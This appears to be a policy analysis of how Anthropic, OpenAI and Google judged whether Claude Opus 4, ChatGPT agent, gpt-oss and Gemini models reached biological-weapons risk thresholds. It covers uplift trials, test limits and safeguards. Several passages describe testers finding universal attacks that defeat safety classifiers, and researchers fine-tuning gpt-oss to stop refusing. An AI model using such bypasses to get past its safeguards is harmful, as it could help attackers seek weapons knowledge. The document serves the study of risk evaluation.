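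Anthropic had decided that it would consider the risk acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or less, and that a ratio of at least 5, or a difference of at least 80 points, would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable limit. With the control group at 25%, a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, and the Opus 4 group's mean was seven points below that. Anthropic considered this too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

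The upper limits may have been impossible to reach. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%. The alternative limit, 80 points above 25%, is 105%. Anthropic does not state the maximum score, but if it was 100%, the highest possible ratio in this trial was 4. The trial could then have shown that a model was acceptable or left the question open, but no result could have reached the level of significant additional risk.

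### How a small control group affects the ratio

Anthropic does not explain what the ± figures in its account of the trial mean. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the control group's true mean could be anywhere from 12% to 38%. With the Opus 4 group's mean held at 63%, the ratio of the two means would be 5.3 at the low end of that range and 1.7 at the high end. If the control group's mean is instead held at 25% and the Opus 4 group's mean moves by 13 points in either direction, the ratio varies much less, from 2.0 to 3.0.

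Fieller's method for a ratio of two means, which allows for both errors at once, gives a range of about 1.6 to 5.4, from comfortably acceptable to above the upper limit. If the ± figures are instead standard deviations among participants, the range is about 1.7 to 4.3 with nine people in each group. If they are standard errors, the control group's true mean could be close to zero, so the ratio has no upper bound. The range includes 2.8 in each case, so Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as proof that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

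By the same arithmetic, the trial alone could not rule out Sonnet 4 either. On the first reading, its ratio of 1.70 has a range of about 1.0 to 3.6, which also includes 2.8. Anthropic described the Sonnet 4 results as initial and said it had tested an earlier version of the model, which was probably less capable than the one it released. The trial better supports a gap between the two models, because that comparison doesn't involve the control group. The gap is 21 points, with a range of about 4 to 38 on the first reading.

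Grading also affects the ratio. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* gives the uplift originally reported for Sonnet 3.7 as about 2.1. Anthropic later reported 1.53, using an updated Deloitte rubric. If both figures describe the same trial, regrading lowered the ratio by about a quarter, which is more than the gap between Opus 4's ratio and the 2.8 limit.

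The ratio of 2.53 compares scores for written plans, so it does not mean that a novice with Opus 4 is two and a half times as likely to make a weapon. Every participant, with or without Claude, had at least one critical failure. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts, which also require materials, practical skill and persistence. But a real attacker could have far longer than the trial's two days, and the policy assumes up to a year. Anthropic said it was unsure how the measured uplift translates into real-world uplift, and that it had funded longer studies of laboratory skill.

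Even so, few developers reported any such trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. The list evidently leaves out some older work, such as OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4o.

### Expert judgement and automated tests

Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte spent three days questioning Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, including versions without safeguards. Anthropic reports that the specialists found Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon. They judged Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7, with some improvements but not enough to increase harm. Both new models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers said that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

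Anthropic used most of the automated tests to try to rule the threshold out. The results were mixed:

| Test | Anthropic's limit | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | Below Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | Below Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

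The virology tasks, which required a model to work through many connected steps with software tools, separated the models most clearly. However, both scores allow five attempts, so they reflect a model's best work more than its typical work. Opus 4 exceeded the upper limit on the first task and fell between the limits on the second. Sonnet 4 fell between the limits on both, a range that Anthropic says requires further evaluation. When Anthropic explained why Sonnet 4 was not a concern, it noted that the model was below the upper limit, but only a score below the lower limit rules a model out.

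On the weapons questions, by contrast, neither new model did better than Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic considered the test unreliable because experts had graded the answers by hand. Opus 4 matched or exceeded the human baseline on three of four public tests of laboratory biology, including Cloning Scenarios, the only published test on which o1-preview had clearly fallen short of experts. Opus 4 remained well below people at interpreting scientific figures. On a difficult virology test, Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded the expert score that Anthropic used as its limit, so the test could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in any of the three models.

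The case for keeping Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 therefore depended on the whole body of evidence, especially Deloitte's view that Sonnet 4 resembled Sonnet 3.7. Weighing all the evidence together is reasonable when every test is weak. But Anthropic had doubts about both models, and its policy gave no figure for how much doubt was too much, so Anthropic had to decide.

Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. One specialist spent two days testing whether it could help experts develop novel threats and found it about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without safeguards. All the models also scored clearly below the lower limit on four of six computational biology tasks. On another test, of unusual problems in harmless biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41. Anthropic treated the similarity as only weak evidence, because a series of small gains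 can cross a threshold unnoticed.

### What ASL-3 added

Under ASL-2, Anthropic already trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and defended their weights against opportunistic theft. Anthropic's report on ASL-3 describes two kinds of added protection. The first makes the model harder to misuse. Separate AI models, called classifiers, check what users send and what Claude writes, and block harmful material in real time. Anthropic also set up monitoring after the fact, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and a process for fixing them. Vetted organisations could obtain exemptions for legitimate scientific work.

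The second kind guards the model's weights against more capable thieves. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls. For example, an employee needs a second person's approval to access the weights, and limits on data leaving secure systems make it harder to copy such large files unnoticed.

At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic designed the protections to stop long, repeated assistance with a weapons project, and accepted that a user might still obtain single facts that are widely available. It focused on countering techniques that reliably defeat the safeguards across many requests and did not try to prevent every isolated failure.

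The security standard did not cover states that specifically target Anthropic. Version 2.2 of the policy also removed protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle the weights. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that the threats behind CBRN-3 did not warrant protection against the wider group, but the change made ASL-3 easier to meet just before the company first had to meet it.

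There is some evidence that the classifiers worked on simple requests. In Anthropic's single-prompt tests, Opus 4 gave harmful answers slightly more often than Sonnet 3.7, partly because it was more capable in biology. When Anthropic repeated the biology prompts with the ASL-3 safeguards on, they blocked every harmful answer. Single prompts are much easier to handle than a determined attacker, and people looking for weaknesses had found a small number of potentially effective ways around the classifiers. Anthropic said it had identified fixes and that it expected its first version of ASL-3 to be imperfect.

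### Acting on doubt

The argument for Anthropic's decision is that wrongly releasing Opus 4 under ASL-2 could help someone cause a catastrophe, while protecting it needlessly would cost money and block some legitimate questions. Anthropic expected the classifiers to add only moderate computing costs, and it could remove the protections if later tests cleared the model. Waiting for proof would have been a poor alternative, because Anthropic found that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold.

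Requiring proof of safety also changes a company's incentives. Ho and Berg note that developers may have a reason to test or report too little, since a finding of danger brings extra work. Weak testing benefits the developer if a model is presumed safe until tests show otherwise. Under Anthropic's rule, it should instead lead to stronger safeguards, provided the developer doesn't count an uninformative test as reassurance. Ho and Berg conclude that the existing tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they consider the precaution "largely justified" because the tests make the danger plausible and cannot rule it out.

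The objection to a rating based on doubt is that it gives the public little information about the actual danger. Opus 4 would have received the same protections whether its true ratio in the planning trial was 1.6 or 5.4. As models become too capable for the available tests, developers will be able to rule out the threshold for fewer of them, and more may receive the higher rating simply because the tests are too easy. OpenAI's precautionary High rating for ChatGPT agent later in 2025 raised the same problem.

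Readers can also mistake this uncertainty for a positive finding. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post written as news of the release emerged, relayed a report that evaluators had found that Opus 4 "may be able to assist novices in building bioweapons". The word "may" keeps the sentence accurate, but it still sounds as if evaluators had found that the model could help novices, when Anthropic had reported that it could not rule this out.

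The objection is a sound warning about how to read the rating, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should have released Opus 4 with weaker safeguards, because a decision about safeguards can be right even when the measurement behind it is poor. The public needs to see the measurement as well as the decision. Ho and Berg found that Anthropic had published more of its biological testing than other developers but still left out the rubric and the reasons for its limits. Some of that secrecy may keep dangerous information from attackers, but stating the maximum score in the planning trial seems unlikely to help them. Without that score, readers cannot tell whether any model could have reached the upper limit.

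## OpenAI's opposite ratings for ChatGPT agent and gpt-oss in 2025

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI warned that it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High. Nineteen days later it published the weights of gpt-oss, which it had judged to be below High even after its researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. The two models scored similarly on several of the same tests, so the opposite ratings reflect how OpenAI handled uncertainty as well as what it measured.

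### The June warning

OpenAI gave the warning in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). The company considered o3, released in April, still below High, but had already applied early versions of its planned safeguards to the model, which let it find and fix faults in them. It considered it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It also conceded that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon.

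OpenAI added that other organisations might not take the same precautions, and that the world might soon face widely accessible AI capabilities in biology. Its own release of gpt-oss seven weeks later raised the same concern.

### ChatGPT agent as a precaution

ChatGPT agent combined the web investigations of deep research with the ability to operate a browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI chose the High rating because its earlier models were already very close to the threshold and this one was somewhat better. It reasoned that each recent gain might look minor by itself, but several together could take a model past the threshold. Anthropic had acted on similar doubts about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

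ChatGPT agent did not score dramatically higher than earlier models on the automated tests. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, it did no better than earlier models, and even GPT-4o had beaten the average human score of 40%. On the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, it beat most individual experts but not their consensus. On the written version of ProtocolQA, it outscored the other models but not the median scientist, who scored 42%. OpenAI had reported 43% for o3 on that test in April, but o3's score fell after the company did more to keep models from finding the answers online.

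Outside specialists saw clearer gains. Eight people from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, used a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks and better on those that require gathering and comparing many sources, an ability they thought would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. The sample is very small, and the comparison favours ChatGPT agent because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong.

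OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the model. They rated it close to a specialist at supplying and explaining information, but less reliable at carrying out tasks on a computer. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience the most. An undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Because the High threshold concerns novices, this evidence supports a precautionary rating better than a finding that the model had reached that threshold.

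### The safeguards and the novice quizzes

To meet the requirements of a High rating, OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse to help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions for risky but legitimate research. A fast classifier checked all the agent's traffic for biology, and a slower reasoning model then allowed or blocked the answer. OpenAI also reviewed accounts, banned users who sought help with weapons, and said it might report extreme cases to the police. The safeguards covered experts working on known threats as well as novices, although the High threshold no longer mentions experts.

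The model alone responded safely to 88% of difficult prompts written by people with doctorates relevant to biosafety, compared with 78% for o4-mini. The reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content in another deliberately hard set. Both figures understate the protection in ordinary use, since an attacker would have to get past every layer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found seven universal attacks, which defeat the safeguards across many requests, and OpenAI fixed all seven. OpenAI accepted that someone might find another after release, but expected to detect and fix it.

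OpenAI also tested novices, contractors with backgrounds in science or technology but not biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes on creating biological weapons, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and one with ChatGPT agent available.

| Quiz subject | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| A toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) |
| A bacterial agent | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) |

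The margins are 95% confidence intervals. A rough calculation from them suggests that the agent changed scores by between −3 and +15 points on the toxin quiz, and between −13 and +11 points on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect (0.6 standard deviations). The results make an effect of that size unlikely, but a moderate benefit remains possible.

These results do not contradict the High rating, because the participants used a version of the product with its safeguards on. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do for a novice if the safeguards failed. An hour is also much less than the weeks or months of persistent use that OpenAI thinks an attacker would need.

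*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for taking precautions without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the system card, objected that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own High standard for security against theft, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to check such a claim. OpenAI had described its access controls and monitoring only in general terms. The precaution became the company's normal practice, and OpenAI also treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as High when it came out in August.

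### Why releasing the weights changes the question

OpenAI's case for ChatGPT agent relied on its continued control of the product, which let it block answers, ban users and fix weaknesses as people found them. It gave up that control with gpt-oss, a pair of text-only models that anyone may download and modify under a free licence. The larger one runs on a single high-end graphics processor. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company could not add protections or withdraw access after release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites this lack of later safeguards as a reason misuse testing is especially important for open-weight models.

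OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, but a skilled user can undo that by fine-tuning the model, or training it further after release. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model is a more durable protection. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data and used about half as much of several biology datasets. The reduction made little measurable difference. On biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way.

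For these reasons, the ordinary version's scores were not enough to determine gpt-oss's rating. OpenAI's framework requires tests that approximate what a plausible attacker could get out of a model, and gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights the company plans to release. OpenAI could therefore rate gpt-oss "below High" only if the most dangerous version such an attacker could make was also below High.

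OpenAI could still release ChatGPT agent, with safeguards, after rating it High. The same rating would probably have stopped the release of gpt-oss, because OpenAI had no safeguard that would reliably survive fine-tuning. OpenAI therefore had a stronger reason to want gpt-oss to fall below the High threshold, so its evaluation of that model deserves closer scrutiny.

### The worst-case study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the larger gpt-oss model that OpenAI's researchers altered as an attacker might. They trained one to stop refusing requests, and the other two to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity respectively. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.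 OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version of gpt-oss with human experts, o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). They added TroubleshootingBench, which asks a model to explain what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, to the tests OpenAI already used. Scientists based the questions on 52 procedures they had used themselves that are not available online, so a model cannot look up the answers.

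| Test | Adapted gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Above the expert score of about 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | Above the 80th percentile (63%), below the consensus (80%) | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (written answers) | Below the median (42%) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
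| TroubleshootingBench | Below the 80th percentile (36.4%) | Lower | Clearly higher |

These comparisons with other models used a near-final version of gpt-oss. In OpenAI's tests of the release version, o3 led on tacit knowledge too. On four further tests run with SecureBio, the adapted model averaged about the same as o3. SecureBio also carried out a wider assessment, which included practical computer tasks and manual questioning, and rated the model below o3 for reliability and depth.

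OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this adaptation, for two reasons. The adapted model was generally no better than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High. It was also worse than experts at diagnosing failed laboratory work, which a novice would presumably need help with.

Both reasons for rating gpt-oss below High are weaker than they first appear. OpenAI had described the models before ChatGPT agent as being on the cusp of High, so a model no better than o3 could still be close to the threshold. ChatGPT agent also scored below the median scientist on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI treated it as High anyway, so failing that test cannot by itself explain the difference in ratings. On the three tests in the table that both models took, ChatGPT agent and the adapted gpt-oss were either both above or both below each expert mark.

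ChatGPT agent was better than gpt-oss at finding and combining sources, and gpt-oss could not read images, which limits its use in a laboratory. But if a High rating applies whenever a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, the published results for gpt-oss support the conclusion that it "did not reach High" much less firmly than that wording suggests.

OpenAI had METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang review a draft of the study before release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as urgent. One result was TroubleshootingBench. Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI rejected this, replying that removing the test would leave a major gap, which shows how much the rating depended on a few troubleshooting tests.

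Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out the model's full ability, and that most of their tests are harmless substitutes for steps in making a weapon. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the assumption behind such tests, arguing that safety assessments overrate tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. If they are right, a model could fail at troubleshooting and still help a determined novice a great deal. His success with explosives is limited evidence about biology, but it is a reason not to assume that only experts can do the hands-on work.

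### Below the line, and little that was new

OpenAI gave two arguments for releasing gpt-oss. The first, about absolute capability, was that even the adapted model was below High. The second, about marginal risk, was that gpt-oss added little to what people could do with existing open models. These arguments are independent because a model could be far below High and still be much better than any other open model, or be above High and add nothing because an equally capable open model was already available.

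The marginal argument grew stronger while OpenAI was still testing. At first the company compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the adapted gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its assessment. OpenAI added them to its comparisons and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

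Wallace and colleagues are somewhat more guarded. They write that gpt-oss may add a small amount of new biological capability, and it clearly beat the other open models on TroubleshootingBench even without adaptation. But they did not adapt the competing models, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could already do with them, which makes the marginal argument more convincing for gpt-oss in particular.

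### Marginal risk and the next release

OpenAI's framework has a clause on marginal risk, but the company did not need it for gpt-oss. The clause applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires of its own models, on three conditions:

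- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The clause changes only the safeguards, so a High model would still be rated High. It would also be hard to use for an open-weight release. If the other developer had published its weights too, OpenAI would have to show that its own downloadable model was better protected.

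Judging a model by its marginal risk makes sense for a single release, because withholding the model prevents little harm if an attacker can download an equally useful one, and it denies everyone else the model's benefits. But small increases in risk add up when many developers reason this way in turn. Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance that a novice succeeds, and the best open model gives a 4% chance. If four developers in turn each release a model that adds 1.5 percentage points, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the fourth model reaches 10%, and nobody can recall any of them.

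Wallace and colleagues also raise this danger, and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could raise capabilities to High or Critical without any obvious jump. OpenAI had reasoned the same way in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High because small gains add up. An absolute threshold with a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, guards against this, since the fourth developer would have to rate its model High however little it had added. But this works only if every developer who publishes weights applies such a threshold.

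### Open models in 2026

Open models have since come closer to the best closed ones, though the two measurements below do not cover biology. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that the best open models had trailed by about four months since January, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on an index of general capability. The newsletter cautions that this estimate uses a generous definition of catching up. On short cybersecurity tasks, AISI measured a gap of four to five months for two leading open models, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

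There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which had both legitimate and harmful uses. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared how often 52 models refused dangerous biology questions. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and the open-weight models refused much less often than the most cautious closed ones.

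GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on a test of practical virology when SecureBio tested it before its release in April 2026, nine months after the release of ChatGPT agent. If GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind GPT-5.5 in biology, it is probably more capable than ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as High in July 2025. By the standard OpenAI applied then, GLM-5.2 would be a strong candidate for the same rating.

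It is unclear whether any developer has formally judged an open-weight model to be at or above a threshold comparable to High. OpenAI was still treating new closed models as High in August 2026, but Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so it had no published threshold to judge the model against. The lack of a High rating for such a model is therefore not evidence that it is below High. Wallace and colleagues thought in 2025 that even small open models might reach that level if AI capabilities kept growing at a similar pace. They called for ways to stop users from retraining models for harmful tasks, and for investment in society's defences against biological threats, which would still help after a dangerous model had become public.

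## Google's alert thresholds and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

On 1 August 2025, four days before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Google published its safety assessment of a new reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The model had reached Google's early warning level for help with CBRN weapons, but Google had not decided whether the model had also reached the capability threshold. OpenAI had dropped its Medium level four months earlier, so it had no intermediate rating. Google has used early warnings since its first safety policy, and in April 2026 it added a lower threshold for less severe harm.

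### How the early warning works

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 May 2024, introduced Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A CCL is a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It is Google's counterpart to OpenAI's High level. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need.

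Models improve between rounds of testing, so a developer that looked only for the CCL might discover too late that a model had passed it. Google therefore runs tests called early warning evaluations and sets an alert threshold somewhat below the CCL. In 2024, it aimed to test its models each time their effective compute (a measure that combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The alert threshold was supposed to be at least one of these intervals below the CCL, so that a model that just missed the alert could improve for a whole interval and still be below the CCL at its next test.

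An alert threshold based on test scores requires Google to know how far a given score is from the Critical Capability Level (CCL). This is difficult in biology because no test covers the whole task of making a weapon. The current policy, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), relies more on judgement, and the alert threshold can now be based on expert opinion as well as test scores. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it, and repeats the assessment for later versions if they have improved enough to undermine the original case for release.

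When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and prepares a response, which usually includes stronger safeguards. If Google finds that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold instead. This is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but if Google moved the threshold without saying so, readers could not compare "below the alert" results between models.

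### From amateurs to expected harm

Google has reworded its biological threshold twice since 2024:

| Version | Who receives help | What the help is for | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024), amateur level | A non-expert | Developing known biological threats | Greater ability to cause severe harm |
| 1.0 (May 2024), expert level | Someone with a doctorate or more | Developing novel biological threats | A possible incident of high severity |
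| 2.0 (February 2025) | A "low-resourced actor" | Scientific protocols with both legitimate and harmful uses | A substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties |
| 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Google's "reference scenarios" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) introduced the current wording of CBRN uplift level 1, and version 3.1 keeps it. A model reaches this level if the help it gives attackers with few or moderate resources, in the scenarios Google has chosen, would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The baseline is a world without generative AI, as in version 2.0.

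Google now defines the people a model might assist by their resources instead of their training, so a trained biologist with little money could fall within the definition. It no longer has a separate level for experts working on novel threats. OpenAI and Anthropic both have one (Critical and CB-2, respectively), but readers cannot tell from a Google rating whether a model has reached that higher level.

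The measure has also changed from a person's ability to expected harm, and the new wording can be read in two ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, which amounts to ten expected deaths a year. The model may have reached the CCL if "severe" describes the attack, but ten deaths may not be enough if it describes the expected harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says that Google sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that call for its most rigorous safeguards. This suggests that Google did not intend to count every small increase, but it doesn't settle which reading is right.

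### What Google tested in Deep Think

Version 2.0 was in force when Google assessed Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several lines of reasoning at once. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says the company ran its full set of tests because the model differed so much from the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google tested the model before adding the CBRN safeguards.

Google began with public multiple-choice tests of biology and chemistry, including ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, which OpenAI had used on o1-preview. It ran each test 100 times, changing the order of the answers each time, and averaged the scores. Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on every test. Google treats the knowledge in these tests as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so the high scores showed only that the model needed closer study.

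Specialists then read the model's written answers to biological, radiological and nuclear questions. The questions ranged from those a non-expert might ask to those that would challenge someone with a doctorate and years of experience. Deep Think's answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate. Some of its answers were potentially usable in practice, but it did not consistently help with all the hardest steps.

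Google says it concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold mainly because of the model's general capabilities and an exercise with 15 experts, eight inside Google and seven outside. The experts worked through specific attack scenarios, looking at everything an attacker with few resources would need. Google then asked them how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the chance of success without the model but estimated that Deep Think gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

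No novices attempted anything with the model, so this is evidence about what experts believe would happen. An expert can discard a wrong answer that would mislead a beginner. Independent testers reported in their interim results that Deep Think's answers were sometimes specific and usable, but that it also made errors only someone with expert knowledge would notice. The experts may therefore have overestimated its value to a novice. But they had limited time with the model, and a real attacker could keep asking for months.

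Google's finding of "uplift in some stages" could also mean a large or a very small increase in overall risk, depending on which steps an attacker would still fail at. Google had asked specialists to identify these bottlenecks, and it noted that real attempts also require restricted materials, tools and specialised skills.

### An alert without advance notice

Google concluded that it needed more study to decide whether Deep Think had reached the CCL. It could not rule this out, so it launched the model with extra safeguards. Anthropic had given the same reason in May for adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

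The safeguards included measures to prevent dangerous answers and limits on how much each person could use the model. An automated system reviewed usage afterwards and passed suspicious cases to human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, who could have the users' accounts disabled. Google reasoned that making a weapon would take many conversations over a long period, giving it many chances to notice. Google's protections against model theft already met the standard it recommended for a model at the CCL. Before launch, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed an internal safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards had dealt with the risks. The model card gives no figures for how often the safeguards worked.

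An alert threshold is meant to give a developer time between the warning and the CCL. In biology, Google had no such time with Deep Think, because the assessment that produced the warning also raised the possibility that the model had already reached the CCL. Google's main protection was having safeguards ready at launch. Alerts worked more as planned in cybersecurity. After Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift, Google responded with safeguards and more frequent testing, and it judged the later Deep Think to be still below that CCL.

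### Tracked Capability Levels

On 17 April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover harm that is "significant but not severe". Biological risks fall under the CBRN TCL, which assumes the same attackers and reference scenarios as the CCL. A model reaches the TCL when its help creates a material risk of attacks that cause this less severe harm.

Alert thresholds and TCLs are both below the CCL. Reaching an alert threshold means that a model may soon reach the CCL. A TCL is a separate capability threshold, and reaching it has consequences even if no model ever goes further.

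| Level | What it indicates | What Google does |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A model may reach the CCL before its next full assessment | Assesses how close the model is and prepares a response |
| TCL | A model could help cause significant harm | Applies safeguards in proportion to the risk, and reviews the remaining risk before external release |
| CCL | A model could help cause severe harm | Does the same, adds a safety case, and recommends Security Level 2+ |

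Version 3.1 also introduces Security Level 2+, which builds on the second of the research organisation RAND's security levels by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google recommends this level only for CCLs. For a model at the TCL, Google must judge that the security it has applied is adequate.

When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other companies' public models can do. If an equally capable model is already available with weaker protection, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Google measures capability against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI, but can judge a release against the models that are public at the time. OpenAI attaches strict conditions to a similar adjustment, but Google treats the comparison as one of several ordinary factors.

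frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI writing in a personal capacity, welcomes the TCLs because they require action before a model can contribute to the worst outcomes. The reviewer objects that Google does not explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm, although this is the only real difference between the two CBRN levels. OpenAI, by comparison, puts figures on severe harm.

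Readers learn more from a named level below the CCL than from "not reached", even without a definition, because it separates a model that could help someone carry out a smaller attack from one that could not. A model that reaches a TCL also cannot go on general release until Google has reviewed the remaining risk, whereas OpenAI's old Medium level did not affect release.

A TCL is less useful for judging how close a model is to the CCL. A model at the TCL may be close to the CCL or far from it, because more harmful attacks are not necessarily harder to carry out. If one improvement helps with both small and large attacks, a model could pass both levels at once. Readers need the alert result to judge how close the model is to the CCL, and the TCL result to judge what it could already help someone do.

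### From "not reached" to Gemini 4 Argon

By the summer of 2026, Google had released two more leading models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In July, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said the company's tests showed that it had not yet reached a critical capability level (CCL) in biology. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) quotes her as saying that Google would not launch a model at that level without appropriate safeguards. Her statement does not settle the question about Deep Think, because Google reworded the CCL seven weeks after publishing Deep Think's model card.

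Google was less definite about its next model, Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that Google at first limited access to trusted cybersecurity partners. Google did so because of the model's cybersecurity ability, so the restriction is not evidence of its biological rating.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model separately against the CBRN CCL and the CBRN TCL. In the report's summary, which thezvi quotes in the commentary *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google describes a significant step up in capability over earlier Gemini models. Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several thresholds, including the CBRN CCL for biological information. It adds that the model could give "informational uplift with severe harm potential" and that Google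 has put new safeguards in place.

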